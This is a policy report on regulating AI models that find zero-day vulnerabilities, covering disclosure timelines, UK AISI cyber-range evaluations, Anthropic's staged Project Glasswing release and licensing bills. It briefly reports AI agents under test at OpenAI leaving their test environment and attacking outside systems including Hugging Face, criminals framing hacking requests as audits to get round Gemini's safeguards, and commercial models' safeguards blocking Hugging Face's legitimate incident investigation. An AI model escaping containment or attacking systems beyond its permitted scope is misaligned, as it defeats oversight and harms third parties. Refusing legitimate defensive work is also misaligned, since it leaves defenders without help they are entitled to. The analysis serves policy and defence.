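# Regulating AI that finds zero-day vulnerabilities: licensing, reporting duties and limits on open-weight models

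## Zero-days, the AI models that find them, and where law can step in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because the maker does not know about it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Until recently, finding zero-days in well-tested software took skilled people weeks. AI models can now do much of this work alone, both for attackers and for the people who repair software.

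Governments can regulate these models in several ways. They can require a licence, which makes it unlawful to do something, such as release a model, without official permission. They can examine a model before release, control its export, or order a company to suspend it. They can also require companies to report flaws and incidents, and limit the publication of models that anyone may download. These tools apply to different people at different times, and understanding the timing requires knowing the usual life cycle of a flaw.

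### From discovery to installed fix

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, sets out the usual steps. The finder picks a piece of software, spots a suspected flaw and validates it, normally by producing an input or procedure that triggers it. The finder then reports the flaw to the software's maker. The maker checks the report, judges its urgency, writes a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), tests it and releases it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. The flaw stops being a zero-day when the patch is released, but it remains dangerous on every machine without the patch.

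A flaw that becomes public normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in an international list. The entry gives the publication date, the maker of the affected product and a measure of severity, and it usually names the finder (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). The list covers only disclosed flaws. A zero-day that one criminal group keeps to itself has no number, so the CVE count does not show how many zero-days exist.

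Most well-meaning finders follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maker first and publishing the flaw only after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom assumes discovery is scarce. Keeping a flaw secret is safe if nobody else is likely to find it within three months. They cite an estimate, from research on human finders, that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. That figure is a poor guide when thousands of people can use the same model to search the same code.

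Developing and installing patches is slow. In every year since 2016, makers have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Meanwhile, attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch and the public notice, and AI companies warn that exploits could follow fixes within hours.

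Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records in 2026 were running at 2.3 times the 2025 level, and that the share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October. Fewer than 3% of the year's records list an AI system as the finder, so the records alone are not enough to prove that AI caused the increase, although finders do not have to mention their tools. The time from report to fix has hardly changed.

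### Weights and access

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and most run only on servers that their developers control. Users send requests over the internet, so the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, block others with filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer can neither see what people do with their copies nor take them back, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests.

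Lbath and colleagues sort AI systems by who can use them, into those that only the developer can use, those open to selected partners, those that anyone can sign up for, and open-weight models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a partner-only system, giving it first to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing.

### How a model searches code

Automatic tools for finding flaws existed long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge amounts of odd input and watches for crashes, while a static analyser scans the code for suspicious patterns. Both produce many false alarms, which experts had to sort through. A language model works more like a human reviewer. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview receives a short instruction and access to a program, reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them, and returns a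 report with a working exploit. Older tools also tend to miss errors of logic, where the program runs without crashing but does something its developer never intended. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that models are good at spotting these errors.

Mosk attributes Mythos Preview's ability to find zero-days to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which every developer wants for ordinary programming. Anthropic did not train the model for this purpose, so a law against training models to hack would not have covered it.

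Attackers and defenders can use the same output from these models. A vendor that receives a report of a flaw wants proof that it is real, and the best proof is often a working exploit. Of the four tasks that Lbath and colleagues examine (finding flaws, validating them, writing patches and checking patches), only writing patches is mainly defensive. A filter that sees only the request has little basis for telling an honest security auditor from a thief, since both may type the same words. Google Threat Intelligence Group has caught hackers telling its Gemini model to act as a security expert and passing off their search for flaws as an audit. One answer is trusted access, which means giving a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users.

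Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from a model, even if both have access to it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can run a model on someone else's network and accept some damage, but a hospital can hardly do that on its own network.

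### How capable the models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the cyber capabilities of AI models in two ways. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. In a cyber range, it has to complete a long series of steps across a simulated network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. On a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

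The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody defended it, it lacked protective software that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but drew no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In May a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. An official who had examined Mythos Preview in April would have had outdated results a month later.

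AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy has none, and its security controls are stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

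The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Its patches dated from before September 2026, and one Windows defence was off for technical reasons.
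- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The setup mistake is probably the most serious of these, because it let the models skip some of the outer defences. But it does not explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Zorz also notes that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

Finding a zero-day in a product is a different task from breaking into a network, and the evidence on it comes from other sources. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. Lbath and colleagues rate this as expert work on code that people had already examined for years. They also estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months on security benchmarks. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*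 that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones when tested on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the rating above the "High" it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either produce, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support the rating. Zero Energy is evidence for the second criterion. The evidence for the first is weaker, given the Elite results.

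### Criminal use so far

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that it had for the first time found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Criminals were preparing to use it in a large-scale attack on a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The flaw was useful only to someone who already had a valid login.

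Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is good, because the code was full of tutorial-style explanations and included an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. The claim that a model also found the flaw is more of an inference, based largely on the flaw being the sort of logic error that models notice. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, but the public evidence does not show whether they used another company's hosted model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. In the first case, that company's safeguards failed, while in the second, no company was in a position to stop them, so the two cases call for different laws.

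Later reports from Britain suggest that the case was unusual. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which covered the NCSC's annual report of 3 November, described software makers fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project patching more than a thousand in a month. Yet experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and the attackers relied largely on cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. For now, criminals seem to gain more from AI by exploiting old flaws quickly than by finding zero-days.

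### The main dates of 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **11 May:** Google reports the criminals' zero-day.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations, by Mosk's count.
- **June:** The US government issues an export-control order against two Anthropic models.
- **July:** AI agents under test at OpenAI leave their test environment and attack outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models.
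- **3 September:** OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, the first model with a Critical cyber rating, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi.
- **Mid-November:** OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra.
- **1 December:** AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

### Where a rule can act

A rule can take hold at six points between the making of a model and the repair of a flaw.

| Point | Who has to comply | Tools |
|---|---|---|
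| Training | Developer | Licence to train |
| Release | Developer | Licence to release; pre-release review; limits on publishing weights |
| User access | Developer | Export controls; trusted access; emergency suspension; incident reports |
| The flaw | Whoever finds it | Duty to report it; rules on coordinated disclosure |
| The software's maker | Maker | Duties to fix flaws and to report attacks on them |
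| Downloaded models | Sites that host weights; firms that rent out computers to run them | Duties to remove models or check customers |

Training is the earliest point at which law can step in, but it is also when officials know least, because the model cannot be tested yet and its abilities may be unplanned. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, for example, was a by-product. Officials can examine a finished model before release, but a pre-release review differs from a licence in that the reviewer may have no power to block the model. After a hosted model is released, the company can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, release is the last point at which a rule aimed at the developer can keep the weights out of circulation. Even a rule that takes effect at release can come too late, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still under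 evaluation.

Controls on user access depend on an intermediary between the user and the model. Export controls are partly access controls because they depend on who receives the technology, which under US law can include a foreign national inside the United States. Once people run downloaded weights themselves, the only intermediaries left are the sites that distribute models and the firms that rent out computing power, and a user who already has a copy and enough hardware needs neither.

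Rules about the flaw and the software's maker apply equally to flaws found by a person, a foreign model or an open-weight model that no regulator ever saw. But they leave a gap, because none of the tools in the table binds the person running an unpatched machine. The attacks that the NCSC described in November targeted known weaknesses, and where a fix for such a weakness already exists, that person has to apply it.

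## Giving a restricted model to selected defenders first

Staged release means giving a model to a chosen group first and to more people later. For a model that finds zero-days, the purpose is to give defenders a head start, so that the makers of important software can search their own code and fix it before attackers have an equally good tool.

In a staged release, the developer chooses who can use the model first and intends to admit others later. This differs from a ban because some people have access from the first day, and from a licence because no official has to approve. A legislature could require a period of defenders-only access, but in the main example so far, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted access voluntarily.

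### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic explained the decision in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without help, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a few partners for defensive work. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. Anthropic had judged under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low.

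The law also left the choice to Anthropic. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but does not explicitly forbid them to release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. European rules are stricter. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows a developer to put a model on the EU market only after judging its systemic risk acceptable. But CMS thinks it is unclear whether EU law applies to a model that nobody in the EU can buy.

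In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi recalls that OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, out of general caution, and that the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was worried about a specific ability it had already observed.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April. In *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, Uren (2026) reports that OpenAI let every customer use the model, relied on safeguards to stop it from providing exploits, and loosened them for security workers who verified their identity. Uren considers GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview similar in capability and notes that AISI found GPT-5.5 possibly better at cyber tasks. But Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits, scoring 57.2 against 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

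### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Anthropic itself; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It pledged up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners were to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities, and many had started several weeks before Anthropic announced the project on 7 April.

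The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The restricted model's severity ratings still need checking, because reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 high or critical ratings they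 assessed in open-source code. Most of the rest were real flaws of lower severity.

A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Each added organisation brings more accounts that an intruder can steal or an insider can share, so giving more defenders access also raises the risk of unauthorised access.

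### The White House objection and the June expansion

In late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. Lowenkron and Anderson reported on 30 April that the White House had told the company that it disagreed with the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, was already using the model. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington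 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's reply, "Compute is not a constraint".

The White House reportedly voiced its disagreement in private talks and issued no order under any statute. Uren found it odd that the White House objected to the more cautious company but did not complain about GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy.

On 2 June, after what it called several weeks of collaboration with its partners and the US government, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations,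 which the first group had largely lacked. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the recipients.

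In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals can apply to join. Chinese and Russian firms have been ineligible throughout. Anthropic does not offer its models in either country, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever they operate.

### Did early access help the defenders?

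Mosk used the launch as a natural experiment. The data cover 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws listed only in China's national database. Mosk linked each flaw to the firm whose product it affected, to its finder where a source named one, and to any known attack that used it. The 13 firms with access are the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. As checks, Mosk also used nine Russian firms and 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet.

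The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after the launch, so it does not matter that one group always disclosed more flaws than the other. Where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a given month, the equation is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

"Access" equals 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's products having more disclosed flaws than a small router maker's. The month effect accounts for changes that affect all firms together. β is therefore the additional proportional growth in disclosures at firms with access. Mosk's estimate is 0.784, a rise of about 120%, or some 36 more disclosures per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier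 level.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Period | Relative change in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | +90% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate term for Claude Opus 4.6 | October 2025 to September 2026 | +63% |
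| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | No effect |

The Russian firms add only ten flaws, which is too few to test the result well. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 matters more, because Anthropic released that model in February and Chinese firms could not use it either. Part of the headline figure may therefore be due to Opus 4.6.

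Timing explains much of the difference between the 40% figure and the larger estimates against Chinese firms, so the 40% figure is weaker evidence against them than it appears. Mosk had to end that comparison in May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in the first two months of access, at about 27% and 68%, and most of the growth came later. Anthropic had released newer models by then, which may account for some of that growth.

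Other results support the view that access to AI produced new discoveries. Before gaining access, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published 32 a month. The growth came from flaws published within three months of receiving a CVE number, so the firms were not just publishing a backlog of old reports. The result holds when any one of the 13 firms is left out.

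Anthropic chose the 13 firms from among the world's largest software makers, which have big security teams, and gave them credits to spend. The study cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of the credits and of managers' attention to a prominent project. A water company with two IT staff might gain far less from the same access.

The Chinese firms also work under different rules, which require them to report flaws to the government and restrict what they may share abroad. A constant difference in rules does not bias the method, but if China's rules had tightened in April 2026, the Glasswing firms would have looked better than they were. Mosk looked for signs of a tightening but found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch. This check would miss any flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

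Mosk's count is also limited to flaws that firms disclosed. The estimated increase is about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly their first month. Most of those were still secret. Mosk found no sign that the partners had become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported, but this measure covers only flaws they had fixed and disclosed. The data also do not measure how many users installed the patches.

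### Outside researchers and attackers

Large software makers pay outside researchers "bug bounties" for reporting flaws. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview, and those who searched Glasswing partners' code now had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Because the researchers kept working, some of the benefit may have spread to firms without access.

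These percentages describe small numbers. Among the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' code, the fall is about one flaw per person every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier trend. Outside reports to these firms still roughly tripled, and most of the increase came from people who had no credited reports in 2024.

The evidence that early access reduced successful attacks, which is what the public needs, is much weaker. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch. This doesn't show that any attacks were prevented, because the share would also halve if firms disclosed twice as many flaws and attackers exploited the same number as before. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws had not changed relative to the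 26 large non-Chinese firms. It stayed at about 6.5 a month across the Glasswing firms, counting flaws exploited within three months of disclosure.

Even the fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it suggestive. It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms.

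The unchanged number is partly good news. Publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures, but Mosk found no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. The estimates rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction. A benefit could also take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch.

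### How long the head start lasts

A head start helps defenders only while attackers lack a comparable tool. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that one company's restraint works only until someone else builds a similar model or open-weight models catch up.

Uren doubts the gap was ever as wide as it looked. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models, directed by software, to rediscover some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An expert with an old model can therefore come close to a novice with a new one, and Uren concludes that keeping new models within a trusted circle for 90 days would probably achieve less than people hope. Provos's result concerns skilled attackers, however, and restricting access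 can still slow down unskilled ones, who are far more numerous. A flaw may also be easier to find once someone has announced that it exists.

### Who should choose the recipients?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders may use the best tools. A developer knows its model better than anyone and can admit new partners quickly, but it also has products to sell, and many of the organisations it might choose are its customers, suppliers or competitors. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack would affect is sensible, but outsiders cannot check how the company applied it to organisations it will not name.

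*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* calls Glasswing the most robust attempt yet at meaningful self-governance for frontier models. It also attributes public fear of AI companies to a sense that they are making decisions that belong to the people and their elected government. That fairly describes what Anthropic did in April.

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, argues for a larger government role. Officials have classified intelligence about who is attacking whom, and companies do not. IAPS also found that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure were less involved in the company programmes than technology firms were. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls on the administration to decide who gets full-strength cyber tools. It proposes verified and logged access for qualified defenders, with a way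 to admit more of them quickly in an emergency.

The dispute in April shows the weakness of this idea. The government was itself using Mythos Preview, and it reportedly objected partly because other users might slow its own work. It was also in conflict with the supplier, Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after talks broke down over the use of Claude models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A government with the power to pick recipients could favour its own agencies or put pressure on a company. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from business and the public sector, might eventually take over such projects. That would reduce both conflicts of interest if neither side controlled the appointments.

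### The cost to those left out

Every launch partner was based in the United States, but their software is used worldwide, so a hospital in Spain benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows. The hospital gains much less if it keeps patient records in a local product that nobody has checked with the model. European officials had no say in choosing the partners. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that Mythos Preview had found flaws in systems that European banks and public services rely on.

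OpenAI offered the European Commission its own model while Anthropic was under this pressure. Around the same time, IAPP, a professional association, reported that Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed at the end of May to make ENISA the first EU body with access to Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control set by a private company, because it makes a country's software security depend on access to foreign models.

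Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Wider access would not close that gap by itself, because a small hospital, for example, may have nobody who can judge a report from the model or write a patch. An article in Lawfare criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for lacking a concrete plan to turn access into defensive capacity where organisations need it most.

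Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, get extra work even if they don't use the model, because other people send them its findings. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which also counts less serious flaws, gives 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. Anthropic says the number of fixes is low partly because most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day window, and partly because maintainers fixed some flaws without a public notice. But it also admits that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

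In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund that gives open-source developers credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Maintainers can use the credits to draft patches faster, but they still have to find the time to check and release those patches.

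## What a licence for AI models would be, and the arguments for and against it

Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back in April 2026, but it could have sold the model to everyone without anyone's permission. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that this left the public "relieved—rather than protected", because the next company might choose differently. It proposes licences for large training runs and a power to pause releases. Others use "licensing" to mean much weaker rules, some of which would not let an official refuse anything.

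### Telling the tools apart

The simplest way to classify a rule is to ask what happens to a developer that releases its model without taking the required step.

A licence makes it unlawful to release a model until an official approves it, whereas under a power to block, the release is lawful unless an official objects. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff, because its delays hold up every model under a licence but none under a power to block.

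Preclearance means that officials examine a particular release and approve it in advance. If the law requires this approval, it is a licence for a single act. A developer can legally skip preclearance where it is voluntary, as it is under Executive Order 14409.

Notification requires a developer to tell the government about a release, and registration requires an entry in an official list. A developer can be penalised for not complying, but does not need approval to release the model. In certification, an outside body states that a model or company meets a standard. A developer can lawfully release a model without certification, but may lose customers or government contracts. RAND compares several such arrangements, including a government programme that authorises developers for federal use and an industry consortium that certifies firms. If a law banned uncertified models, the certificate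 would become a licence.

A licence can cover a model, a developer or a use:

- **A model.** The US aviation regulator approves each aircraft design before anyone may build copies of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a similar system for AI, with approval needed to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it.
- **A developer.** A bank needs a charter to operate, but not a separate permit for every loan. An AI company could likewise need permission to do frontier work at all.
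- **A use.** *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes scoring each planned deployment for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. This could suit a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis. It would do little about zero-days, because a criminal would not apply.

### From the 2023 proposals to those of 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences in *Frontier AI Regulation*. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing system run by an independent body.

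Altman's company, OpenAI, now asks for less than it did before. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the blueprint OpenAI published in June, which would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests were not finished by a deadline. Altman has also renewed a call for international standards, with the countries that adopt them sharing access to the technology, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026).

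Hawley and Blumenthal have also moved away from a full licence. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, but it would not require the system to pass. It would also have the Energy Department recommend a permanent scheme within 360 days, which could include licences. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September.

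Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that governments should have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out several ways to do this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants to go further and require companies to get a licence before they build frontier systems, according to AInauten's *Stuart Russell fordert KI-Lizenzen vor dem Chernobyl-Moment der Frontier-Modelle*.

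Two other plans are before the Senate. Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) early access to frontier models (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill that would let the government block the release of some models, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

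| Proposal | Before release | If the developer goes ahead anyway | Can an official refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | No penalty | No |
| Warner bill | Register the model; give the NSA access 21 days ahead | At least $100,000 a day for withholding access | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in testing; hand over code, weights or data on request | At least $1 million a day | No |
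| OpenAI blueprint | Submit the model to CAISI | Breach before the deadline, lawful after it | No |
| Anthropic framework | Test the model and publish the results; regularly engage an outside evaluator | Fines or a ban on further releases | Yes, on listed grounds |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Breach if the government has blocked the model | Yes, subject to court challenge |

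None of these is a full licence, because none makes every covered release wait for official approval. The Warner bill could come close in practice. King & Spalding notes that the fine would apply while a model is available without the guidance that testing produces, but the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days.

The size of a fine also matters. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could treat a fine of $100,000 a day as a cost of doing business, but it could hardly do so with a fine of $1 million a day.

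The case for a true licence depends on five claims: that some models give attackers more help than defenders can cope with at once, that officials can measure the danger before release, that a public body should decide whether a model is released, that delaying release gives defenders useful time, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If any of these is false, a weaker measure may be better.

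### Can defenders absorb what attackers gain?

Models find flaws much faster than people repair them. Attackers who get a model on the same day as defenders can search for the same flaws and exploit any that haven't been fixed.

Critics reply that strict release rules also hold defenders back. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, worries about start-ups and independent researchers who build defensive tools. CEPA's *Cybersecurity* cites the July attack on Hugging Face. When the company tried to investigate the attack with Western commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. CEPA also cites the security expert Anne Neuberger, who expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers.

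A licence is meant for the months just after a model appears, though Neuberger may be right about the long run. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need access to models that will do security work, and a licence could make that access a condition of release.

People also disagree about how sudden the danger is. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes current cyber abilities as part of a long trend, although it says they pose credible risks. A steady trend can still overwhelm software makers if they do not fix flaws any faster. So far, test results support this part of the case better than crime reports do, because the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described in November used known weaknesses.

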